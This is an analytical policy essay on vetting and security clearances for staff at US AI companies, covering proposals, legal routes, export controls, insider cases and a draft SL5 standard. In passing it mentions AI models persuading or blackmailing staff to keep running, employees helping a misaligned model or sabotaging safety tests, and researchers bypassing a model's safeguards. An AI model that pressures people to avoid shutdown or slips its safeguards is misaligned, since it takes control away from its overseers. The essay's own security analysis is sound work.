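| Harris and Harris | Faster vetting that the government certifies | Everyone on a national project | Mainly Chinese espionage |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Government help with company vetting | Staff at AI companies | Includes people who want AIs to be free |
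| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | A government-funded AGI programme | Left to the executive branch | None in the recommendation |

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, depicts a clearance requirement. Under a Defense Department contract, everyone who works on the leading company's models has two months to get a clearance. Most get one. The company sidelines or fires some foreigners, some people with suspect political views and some who sympathise with AI safety, because it fears they might become whistleblowers. One spy keeps his access anyway. The scenario illustrates how an employer could use a clearance rule to get rid of critics, though it isn't evidence that one would.

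### Employees who would free an AI

Of the four proponents, only Hendrycks and colleagues name loyalty to AI as a reason to worry about staff. They mention insiders who think AIs "should be free", and quote Sutton, who expects AI to succeed humanity. They propose vetting as a precaution rather than a response to known cases.

Aschenbrenner worries about AI systems that escape human control, but his remedy is to isolate the computers. He doesn't suggest asking employees what they think about AI.

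Harris and Harris blame transhumanist ideas (roughly, that people should use technology to go beyond human limits) for some of the labs' dislike of strict security, but they do not propose vetting people for holding them. More importantly, they expect that future AI systems may be able to persuade their operators to do things they normally wouldn't. They propose testing how persuasive each model is and forbidding anyone to work alone with a model above a certain level.

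Unlike a background check at hiring, that rule could protect against an employee who began to sympathise with a model later.

### How far the Manhattan Project comparison goes

Aschenbrenner has a good example of the value of secrecy. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. His colleague Leo Szilard begged him not to publish, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. In Germany, Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would absorb too many neutrons. He had no published result to check it against, and the German project turned to heavy water. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project, though some historians put more weight on the cost of making graphite pure enough.

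But Fermi and Szilard kept this secret voluntarily, before the Manhattan Project existed. Both had come to America from fascist Europe, and neither was yet a US citizen. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against employing either of them on secret work. Strict vetting might therefore have excluded them both.

Another difference is that the government owned the atomic bomb project and had no customers for its product, whereas AI companies sell their models to the public. Harris and Harris report that big technology firms expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to almost a fifth of federal discretionary spending. Since the government could hardly pay for all this, they suggest letting investors profit from models that the project can sell securely. The project's researchers would then be making both a state secret and a commercial product, and somebody would have to decide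 which parts of their work were secret.

The proponents don't want to copy the wartime arrangement. In a June 2024 podcast quoted in the newsletter Control Plane, Aschenbrenner described the future project as a joint venture between labs, cloud providers and the government. Most of the specialists Harris and Harris consulted, including people in government, doubted that officials could run it well from day to day. Harris and Harris would limit the government to broad supervision, with close oversight of security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

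Supporters of clearances reply that the comparison only needs to hold for security. A company cannot run a counterintelligence service, and RAND's experts also doubted that companies alone could stop the most capable states. This is reasonable, but it is a stronger argument for government help in general than for clearances.

The government has had serious security failures of its own. Ladish describes how the Chinese theft of its vetting files exposed even CIA officers who weren't named in them. The officers were posing as diplomats, so the Chinese could look for supposed State Department officials who should have had a clearance record but didn't. Aschenbrenner concedes that the government's record is imperfect, but thinks nobody else has the experience to protect secrets this important.

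Aschenbrenner also expected the government to step in as AI grew more powerful. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later review of his forecasts, notes that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he predicted. The White House's 2026 memorandum likewise relies on companies being willing to cooperate.

### Whether secrecy keeps a lead

Vetting can preserve a lead only if rivals would otherwise rely on stolen work. Harris and Harris call Chinese labs genuine contenders "even absent espionage". They credit DeepSeek, a Chinese company, with three fairly simple techniques that made its use of computing power more than ten times as efficient. DeepSeek published the techniques, so American companies could use them too.

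They also advise readers to assume that the Chinese government has all of the US labs' algorithmic secrets and has passed them to its own companies. Yet they report that, according to DeepSeek's chief executive, access to chips is the main limit on Chinese progress. If both are true, the secrets were not enough for China to catch up, and protecting them may matter less than controlling chips. If the secrets are decisive, China probably does not have all of them.

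Proponents reply that past leaks don't excuse future ones. That is true, but it doesn't show how valuable the next secret would be.

Aschenbrenner argues that security is worth the slowdown because the country is better off with an edge that grows at 90 per cent of full speed than if everything is stolen and it has no edge. This comparison leaves out how fast a rival advances without stealing anything. Suppose China's own research advances at 80 per cent of the full American pace. Without theft or a slowdown, the United States extends its lead by a fifth of a year's progress each year. If security slows American research by 10 per cent, the lead grows by only a tenth, half as much. If China's pace were 90 per cent, the same slowdown would stop the lead from growing.

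Security would still be worth the delay if theft would otherwise wipe out the lead, but that is much less clear if theft is only occasional. Clearances would also have to prevent enough theft to justify their share of the delay, and none of these texts estimates that share.

Aschenbrenner's better reply is that even a modest lead could be valuable at the right moment. A country with a lead of one or two years, rather than one or two months, could spend an extra six months on making superintelligence safe. This gives people who worry mainly about AI safety a reason to support strict security, whatever they think of American military power.

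In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in "Situational Awareness" that US labs would leak the key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, and the public evidence does not settle whether he was right. If he was, clearances introduced now could protect only later breakthroughs.

### Whether the argument feeds a race

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses Aschenbrenner of helping to create the danger he describes. It draws on the scholar Nathan Sears, who argued that countries failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's shared security. On this view, each government that treats AI as a weapon gives the others a reason to do the same.

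Harris and Harris accept that a national project could lead to escalation, and they want it to work with offensive operations that slow down Chinese AI. But they argue that private companies already claim to be building something like a superweapon, so rivals will respond whether or not the government takes part. They also say that no national security professional they spoke to took seriously the idea of cooperating with China or Russia on this.

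Proponents argue that China is already racing, citing its plan to invest one trillion yuan in AI infrastructure. They value the plan at $275 billion by adjusting for Chinese prices, but it is worth about $137 billion at the official exchange rate. China announced it within days of Stargate, an American data centre project with $100 billion in committed funding. The timing fits the critics' view that each side reacts to the other, though it may be a coincidence.

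The charge is much weaker against vetting on its own. A background check doesn't threaten anyone, and a company can vet its engineers without joining a military programme. Hendrycks and colleagues take roughly this position, opposing a Manhattan Project for AI but supporting better vetting. There is some tension in this, because their form of deterrence works only if rivals can see what a country is building, and informants inside a company are one way to see it. Still, it is possible to reject the race and accept the case for checking staff, as they do.

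### Clearances for receiving secrets

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also asked the government to speed up clearances for people in the AI industry. It made the request in its response to a White House consultation on AI policy. Anthropic wanted companies and intelligence agencies to share information about threats, and some of that information is classified.

Anthropic wanted clearances so that its staff could learn the government's secrets, which is almost the reverse of Aschenbrenner's proposal to use them to decide who may work on a company's own secrets. Under Anthropic's approach, an engineer without a clearance could go on training models as before. Harris and Harris also support sharing government information with the labs, and recommend regular threat briefings and a quicker way to declassify useful warnings.

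The Institute for Progress (2025) proposed something between the two. It wants the government to help the builders and operators of advanced AI data centres with personnel screening, and to make security requirements a condition of federal assistance. Companies that built data centres without that assistance would not have to meet the requirements.

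## How a government could vet staff at private AI companies

As of December 2026, no published US law or directive appears to require staff at private AI companies to hold a clearance because they work on frontier models. Staff who handle classified information under a government contract need one, as they would at any defence contractor. Employers decide how to vet everyone else. Some federal policy is secret, since NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June, ordered a classified annex within 90 days. But a secret clearance requirement is very unlikely, because the hundreds of private engineers it covered would have to know about it.

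The US government could vet staff at private AI companies in five ways. It could make vetting a condition of federal contracts, classify model weights or the methods used to produce them, ask Congress for a new law, use export controls, or offer vetting help to companies that want it. Each route needs a different legal authority and would cover different people.

### Conditions in federal contracts

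The government can set terms for companies that sell to it without a new law. An agency could make vetting a condition of a contract even when the work is unclassified. For example, it could require vetting for everyone who can alter a model that the armed forces use. The condition would bind only companies that want the contract. It would normally cover only the staff who do the work, but an agency could extend it to anyone with access to the underlying model's weights. Since companies often adapt the same model for government and commercial customers, this broader condition could cover most of the people whom supporters of clearances worry about.

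Mitch and colleagues outline a milder scheme. The White House budget office would set the policy, and the agency that already approves cloud services for federal use would also approve AI developers. Requirements would be stricter for more sensitive uses, outside assessors would check compliance, and the government could suspend or withdraw its approval. The researchers expect this scheme to provide only a medium level of security, because very strict terms would lead some developers to give up federal business.

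NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, through contract clauses or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. These provisions don't require vetting or mention clearances, but an agency worried about secret changes to a model has an obvious reason to ask who can make them. Crowell & Moring expected officials to turn the memorandum's principles into contract requirements, so a vetting clause could appear without debate in Congress.

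A company can also refuse the government's terms. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows of the Council on Foreign Relations, discusses a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic would not drop two contractual limits, on lethal autonomous weapons and on domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. Horowitz questions how the country benefits from losing one of the world's leading AI companies.

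Government contracts may not be worth enough to make AI companies accept a clause that requires staff vetting. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal from November 2026, puts the Pentagon's 2025 spending on bringing commercial AI into military and intelligence work at nearly $200 million. That is a small sum for an industry that spends hundreds of billions on infrastructure. If a company refused the clause, its staff would remain unvetted and its models would be just as dangerous.

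### Classifying weights or methods

If officials could classify model weights, the existing clearance system would apply to everyone who handled them. The current executive order on classification does not cover weights that a company developed with its own money. A president could rewrite the order, but the company could then sue, with a serious case that the government was restricting its speech and taking its property.

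Congress has occasionally allowed the government to keep private work secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The courts have never settled how far this rule binds private citizens. In 1979 the government won an injunction to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case after other publications printed similar information.

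The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government bar inventors from disclosing what they describe in a patent application. The law would be of little use for AI because a company that wants to keep its weights secret has no reason to apply for a patent on them.

Classifying methods would be harder still. A company can lock up a file of weights, but everyone who helped develop a training method remembers it, including people who now work for a competitor. As soon as officials classified a method, the company would have to get clearances for all the staff who use it or move them to other work. If another company discovered the method independently, officials would have to tell its researchers that they could no longer discuss their own idea.

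### A new law

Congress could avoid these problems by requiring people to be vetted before they can access an unclassified asset. Only this approach could cover the American and foreign staff of every developer above some threshold, whether or not the company sells to the government.

Under the strictest approach Mitch and colleagues describe, a new institute in the Commerce Department would register high-risk AI models, assign each a risk tier, approve the developer's security plan and carry out inspections. It could order corrections, impose penalties and suspend a company's operations. They expect this approach to bring the most security and the heaviest burden. Staff vetting would be one of many possible requirements, and the law could leave the final decision about each employee to the company.

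Congress would also have to decide what rights a rejected employee has. William Greene, an engineer and executive at a private defence contractor, lost his job in 1953 after the Navy withdrew his access to classified information. The government relied partly on informants whom he could not question. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959) the Supreme Court ruled in his favour, because neither Congress nor the president had clearly authorised this procedure. President Eisenhower then issued an order that gave contractors' employees a right to a hearing in most cases. AI staff who lost their jobs under a new vetting law would probably also complain that they could not question the sources used against them, particularly if the evidence came from intelligence sources.

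So far Congress has considered only guidance for officials. Under the "AI Security Playbook" in the intelligence authorisation bill, the Director of National Intelligence would have to consult AI developers, researchers and other agencies about protecting advanced systems. ClearanceJobs illustrates the part about clearances with a hypothetical government programme that builds AI in a highly secure environment. Engineers would join voluntarily, and those who stayed at their companies would not need a clearance. Congress passed the intelligence authorisation for fiscal year 2026 as part of the annual defence act, which became law in December 2025.

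### Export control and foreign staff

The government already judges some private employees under export law. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). A foreign person is broadly anyone who is not a US citizen, permanent resident, or protected person such as a refugee.

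Some deemed exports need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to Just Security, each application covers one person and includes a résumé, which officials use to judge the risk that the technology will reach someone who shouldn't have it. The employee must stay away from the controlled work until the officials decide. This is quite close to a clearance, but it applies only to foreigners, so an American who planned to sell a model's weights or free the model would not have to apply.

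Companies in other industries manage these rules with a technology control plan, a written procedure for who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. BIS expects such a plan to cover six things:

- management commitment
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation

Just Security argues that every frontier developer whose foreign staff might reach controlled information should have a plan for that possibility. An aircraft manufacturer can log who opened which file, but an AI company's internal models can also generate controlled information in response to the right question. Just Security therefore recommends logging what staff type into internal models and what the models return. The risk is greatest for people who test a model's knowledge of weapons, since the tests may produce information they are not allowed to see.

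Under the separate rules for defence goods, officials can consider more than citizenship. The rules allow some transfers if a company screens its employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel, business ties or continuing contact with a government's agents. However, official policy is to refuse Chinese citizens licences for defence technology, and the exceptions that let nationals of partner countries see some other controlled technology without a licence do not apply to them.

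#### The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June

The government has used export law to restrict access to AI models by a frontier developer's own staff. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the company by letter that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or a related model, Mythos 5. The directive, as quoted in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, explicitly included "foreign national Anthropic employees".

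Nobody had accused those employees of anything. According to press reports summarised in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards that let users get help finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at such short notice. Late that Friday, it disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, 2026).

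Lutnick acted through an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that particular exports need a licence and does not require a public rule. He cited two powers. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other allows licence requirements where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm Mayer Brown found several things about the letter unusual:

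- The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, as distinct from its weights or source code.
- It counted remote use of a model as an export, although BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 had taken the opposite view of cloud software.
- A bill to give BIS power over remote access was still before Congress, which suggests that lawmakers thought it lacked that power.
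- The requirement covered people from every foreign country, while the rule on military intelligence is tied to specific ones, such as China and Russia.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, partly on the ground that it went beyond the department's legal authority.

Foreign staff regained access in two steps. On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5. A third letter, dated 30 June and quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models, "including deemed export". The restriction on staff lasted two weeks for Mythos 5 and 18 days for Fable 5. The 26 June exemption covered Anthropic's foreign employees as a group and did not depend on a judgement about each of them.

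The episode shows that the government can shut employees out of a model overnight, without a new law and without reviewing anyone individually. It is weaker evidence that the government could keep them out, because the department withdrew the controls after less than three weeks. It is also somewhat uncertain whom the directive covered. RUSI quotes it as covering any "foreign national", while Mayer Brown and Just Security say it covered foreign persons. The terms differ for permanent residents, who are foreign nationals but, under export law, not foreign persons.

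Other companies wondered whether they would be next, judging by the headline of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. According to Just Security's summary of that report, officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees at US labs from frontier models altogether, but industry objections kept the idea out of President Trump's 2 June executive order on AI. This is one outlet's account of private discussions, though the letter sent ten days after the order makes it easier to believe.

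A ban on foreign nationals would be a poor substitute for vetting, because it would exclude trustworthy Canadians without stopping Americans who spy for other countries. Just Security, which opposes a ban, also argues that the industry would lose many researchers.

### Voluntary partnerships

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 instead lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as something that partnerships between agencies and willing companies "may include", so agencies could offer other help and no vetting. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company could not compel the government to check its staff. It also cannot supply the new legal authority that RAND's tailored investigations would need.

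According to Just Security, a particular advantage of federal help is that investigators could keep sensitive intelligence to themselves and give the company only a recommendation about access. This might also ease some conflicts with state employment law. But the company would have to trust the recommendation without knowing the reasons for it.

The memorandum also tells the federal personnel office to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government who can help with national security problems. Members who worked on classified problems would need clearances, and an agency would have a reason to sponsor them. In time, this could put a number of cleared people inside AI companies without a general clearance requirement. Crowell & Moring wonders whether companies that want business with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies will be informally expected to take part.

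Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships. The government's most visible steps around that date concerned models, not staff. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. None of these is staff vetting, though the internal team might notice an employee who had weakened a safeguard, because it checks whether the controls work.

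On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. In August, the government completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had not published it, so the public could not tell whether it included anything about staff.

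### Four industries where the government vets private workers

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes that the government treat AI as it treats nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would define levels of hazard and the safeguards that each level requires. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. Staff vetting is not one of these three main elements, but the comparison suggests it, because people who work with nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens must pass government-mandated checks. Port workers must also pass such checks, and many people at chemical plants had to until 2023.

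| Workplace | Main checks | Who decides on access |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power plants | Identity, employment, credit, references, criminal record, psychological assessment | The plant operator |
| Laboratories with dangerous pathogens | FBI search for legal bars, such as serious crimes or suspected terrorism | A federal department, then the laboratory |
| Chemical plants (until July 2023) | Identity, criminal record, right to work, terrorist watch list | The plant operator |
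| Ports | Identity, immigration status, criminal record, terrorism databases | A federal agency issues the card, then the port admits the holder |

Vetting at nuclear plants comes closest to what an AI company would need. Under a federal rule, 10 CFR 73.56, anyone who wants to enter a plant's protected areas without an escort must be "trustworthy and reliable". The rule mentions the potential for sabotage, which RAND's security levels for AI leave out. The operator investigates the applicant, sends their fingerprints to the FBI and arranges a psychological assessment. Supervisors and colleagues then have to report worrying changes in behaviour. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks at least every five years, and every three years for people in the most sensitive jobs. Foreign citizens can qualify, and anyone the operator rejects can ask for a review.

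Tens of thousands of people work at American nuclear plants under this system, but it is hard to know how many saboteurs the system has kept out. In 2010 Yemen arrested a suspected al-Qaeda member who had passed the checks and worked as a labourer at several American plants until about two years earlier. There is no public evidence that he harmed any of the plants. The checks may have been accurate at the time, since a person's beliefs can change after an investigation. An AI engineer's beliefs could also change after months of work with a persuasive model.

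Laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins must register their staff with the government. The FBI checks its databases for specific legal bars to access, including a serious conviction, illegal drug use, suspected links to terrorism and suspected work for a foreign power. Citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism cannot have access unless they are permanent residents. Approval lasts up to three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess each person's suitability and keep monitoring them.

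The best-known insider case in biosecurity is the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, had posted the letters. He died in 2008 before any trial, and a scientific review later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. In 2009 a federal biosecurity advisory board advised against a national reliability programme for staff at pathogen laboratories, similar to the one for people who work with nuclear weapons, partly because there was little evidence that such screening could predict who would misuse a pathogen. RAND's proposal to use the nuclear weapons programme as a model for AI staff faces the same objection.

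A US law required high-risk chemical plants to confirm workers' identities, criminal records and right to work, and to submit their names for a check against the government's terrorist watch list. The government did not routinely tell a plant about a match, because it might want to investigate the person first. The screening stopped when Congress let the law lapse in July 2023. CISA, the agency that ran it, had been checking about 9,000 names a month. Mitch and colleagues report that the programme found at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism, citing a CISA article about the harm of letting the law expire.

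Ten matches would be about one in every 10,000 names if the programme had run at that rate for only one year, and it ran for longer. A similar check on the thousand or so people with the most sensitive access at AI companies would most likely find nobody. The check would still have value, because it is cheap and one real match could matter a great deal. But a company should not take a clean result as a sign that its staff are safe.

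Port workers who need to enter secure areas without an escort carry a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, which around two million people hold. The Transportation Security Administration checks each applicant's identity, immigration status and criminal record, and searches terrorism databases. Convictions for espionage or treason disqualify someone permanently, but applicants can ask for a waiver for many lesser convictions. The right to challenge a refusal matters because, as Mitch and colleagues warn, incomplete or outdated records can flag innocent people.

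Outside evaluations of the port scheme have been mixed. In 2011 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, got into ports with counterfeit cards and with real cards obtained by fraud. A 2020 RAND evaluation found that the scheme was most useful against known or suspected terrorists. Name checks on AI staff would likewise be most useful against people the authorities already knew about or suspected.

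All four schemes are based on acts of Congress and apply whether or not the worker sees classified information. The nuclear rule would probably be the best starting point for AI companies, because it covers sabotage, is open to foreigners and requires continued vetting after the first check.

### Outside the United States

Other governments have mostly left companies to vet their own AI staff, or have applied vetting to universities. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to run background checks on people who could get access to unreleased model weights. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme requires some foreign researchers to get government approval before they work in sensitive fields at universities and research institutes, but it does not cover ordinary staff at private AI companies. RUSI reports that a group of British firms,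 including the defence contractors BAE Systems and Babcock, plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Many people at such contractors already hold clearances for other work, so a British project could have cleared staff even if no law required it.

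## How AI companies vet their own staff

A clearance would add to the checks AI companies already do, so its value depends on what those checks miss. The companies disclose little about them. Most of the evidence comes from company statements, press reports citing unnamed sources, a securities filing and court papers from a few cases.

### Checks, recruits and closed buildings

Anthropic has disclosed the most, partly because it had to file an account of its business and risks with the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, before its shares began trading in November 2026. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic says that people with false identities have tried to get jobs there and that it expects more attempts. Anthropic also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could pressure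 employees after they join.

Nearly a third of the 335-page filing concerns risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, since investors may sue over one they left out. The warning about pressure on staff is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tried to pressure them. The statement about false applicants is stronger evidence, because Anthropic said this had already happened.

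Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has also hired people from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff, according to Constantin's summary of the newspaper's report. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* describes plans the company announced in March 2025 to search for hidden microphones, tie permissions to each person's role, and give staff incentives to report risks. Anthropic also planned "multiple clearance levels", which are internal categories for controlling which employees may see which data and do not involve the government.

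Anthropic has also changed what it promises about insiders. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays a critic's charge that the company weakened insider protections in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards for increasingly capable models. The charge has some basis, because in May 2025 Anthropic revised the policy so that ASL-3, the standard it was about to apply to its newest model, no longer had to stop "sophisticated insiders". The term covered people who had or could request access to systems that process the weights, and most clearance proposals concern these people. Anthropic may have continued to monitor them anyway, and it has since rewritten the whole policy.

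OpenAI has hired from the CIA. Its head of corporate security since August 2025, Aristedes Mahairas, spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the National Security Agency. Turnstiles and "tented spaces" close off parts of its offices. Meta's Superintelligence Lab works in a Menlo Park building that is closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Closing the building limits what other employees can learn, but it doesn't protect against an insider who works there.

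Google has said less about its staff. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protection roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. RAND's benchmark for SL4 includes an insider-threat programme, but outsiders can't tell from the recommendation whether Google runs one.

No company explains in these statements what its background checks cover, which findings would disqualify an applicant, or how often it turns someone down. The former intelligence officers may be very good at this work, but outsiders can't tell. A company that wanted to resist a clearance requirement would have a stronger case if it published some of these details.

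### Three insider cases

The best-documented case is that of Linwei Ding, the engineer whose indictment Aschenbrenner cited. Google hired Ding, a Chinese citizen, in 2019 to work on software for its supercomputing data centres. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files concerned the data centres where Google trains and runs its large models, not model weights.

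Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese technology company recruited him as its chief technology officer. It paid him $14,800 a month plus a bonus and shares, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Ex-Google engineer charged with stealing AI secrets for Chinese firm*, and he didn't tell his managers. He also founded his own AI company. From October 2022 to March 2023 he worked in China for the company that had recruited him. In December 2023, when he was in China again, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google entrance so that he seemed to be in the office. HuffPost's *Ex-Google Engineer Charged With Stealing A.I. Secrets For Chinese Companies* reports that Google noticed only when he moved more files to a personal account while in China. That was about a year and a half after the first upload.

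The FBI arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. His motives seem to have been money and ambition. He had told investors in Beijing that his company could copy and improve on Google's computing platform. Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’* reports that Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer, later told senators that Ding had used the technology to build a company.

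The arrest at OpenAI in October 2026 has not yet led to a verdict. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old engineer, had joined the company in July 2025. Security staff found a recorder in a conference room during a sweep on 30 September, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company*.

They found it plugged into the back of a television and wrapped in toilet paper. The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building allegedly showed Alfozan near it about six times in September, although he had no permission to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera, which filmed him looking behind the television on 5 October. The same day, staff found a second recorder in a bag he had left in another room.

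At his first court appearance, he faced a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026). Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage at that stage. The complaint gives no motive for the recordings, as AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* notes. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data.

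The third case is a civil dispute between American competitors. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential files about its Grok models around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI. The company also said he had sold about $7 million of xAI shares. If the allegations are true, he was presumably trying to advance his career. Clearance investigators look for ties to foreign governments and would have little reason to object to an engineer who might join an American rival.

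None of the three cases is publicly alleged to have involved sympathy for AI. This is weak evidence that insiders with such sympathies don't exist, because copied files and hidden recorders leave traces that a security team knows how to look for. An engineer who deliberately ran a safety test badly might leave no trace, and her employer might assume she had made a mistake. Anthropic's filing raises the related possibility that a model could blackmail people into keeping it running. An employee who gave in would be acting out of fear, so checking her opinions beforehand would not identify her as a risk.

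Companies identified Ding and Alfozan through surveillance, not background checks. Ding had worked at Google for about three years before his first upload, so even a perfect investigation in 2019 might have found nothing. Continuous vetting would have had a better chance of catching him because it covers foreign travel and suspicious financial activity, and Ding spent months in China while drawing a second salary.

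But neither man could have held a clearance, because neither was a US citizen. A clearance requirement would have kept them from sensitive work along with every other foreign colleague, without any investigator judging them individually. Mint's *AI national security threat* reports that Alfozan is a lawful permanent resident, so a rule aimed at foreign persons under export law would have missed him. The same article quotes Amy Kremer, chair of the advocacy group Humans First, who sees foreign nationals at AI companies as a security threat. She makes a fair point that a spy can learn a lot without stealing a model, such as who a company's partners are. Restricting access to the weights would not stop that kind of spying, whatever the spy's nationality.

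### Five tiers of private vetting

The most developed public plan for stricter company vetting is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026). They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. The draft is dated March 2026 and appeared publicly in May. No company has to follow it. Its acknowledgements include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a note that this does not imply endorsement.

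In *Security*, an undated talk, the standard's lead author, Lisa Thiergart, estimated that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few doing some of SL4. She stressed that this was her own estimate. RAND's benchmarks call for background checks on all staff only at SL3 and above.

Under the draft, a company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, and review the assignment each year. The level depends on how much access the position gives to security-critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the models the company has decided need SL5 protection. SenL-1 is for positions with ordinary corporate access, and SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights. A separate framework document contains the full definitions and the criteria for approving or rejecting people.

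| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Long questionnaire, rescreening every 18 months, periodic criminal checks, account audits | Nondisclosure agreement, acknowledgement of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Similar monitoring to SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Also reporting foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also two-person approval for critical operations, notice of travel |
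| SenL-5 | Interviews, rescreening every 13 months, intensive monitoring of work on isolated systems | Also special rules for custodians, restrictions after leaving |

The questionnaire is a "Private SF-86", based on the government's form but checked only against sources that a private company can lawfully use. Everyone would fill it in, including people at SenL-1 who never work with a model. This seems excessive for an office manager, and the company would have to protect a large store of private information. Rescreening would be less frequent than the six-monthly checks RAND recommends for people with access to weights, though monitoring would continue in between.

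Only people at SenL-5 could enter the secure rooms without an escort. Visitors and staff at SenL-4 would need a SenL-5 escort throughout, and at least two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Critical operations on the weights would need the approval of two people, at least one of them a custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this especially important because they expect private vetting to miss some sophisticated adversaries.

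The draft aims to prevent sabotage as well as theft. It treats a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to such models for a later version. The staff sections mention foreign contacts, travel and second jobs, but they don't discuss an employee who might choose to help the model. The two-person rules would also hinder such an employee, who would need to persuade or deceive a colleague.

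The draft describes its tiers as the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances. Whether they are strong enough for SL5 is one of its main open questions. The draft assumes an attacker who can spend up to $1 billion over several years and use the equivalent of 1,000 experts. It suggests that companies may need government help against such an attacker, through classified contracts, shared information or a new law. It also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, which is important because the industry employs many of both.

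### What a company cannot find out

A company can ask an applicant about her foreign contacts and search public and commercial records, but it cannot ask the CIA whether a cousin she mentions works for an intelligence service. If she leaves the cousin out, the company may never learn that he exists. Deliberately lying on the government's SF-86 is also a federal crime, while an applicant who lies on a company's copy of the form will usually lose only the job.

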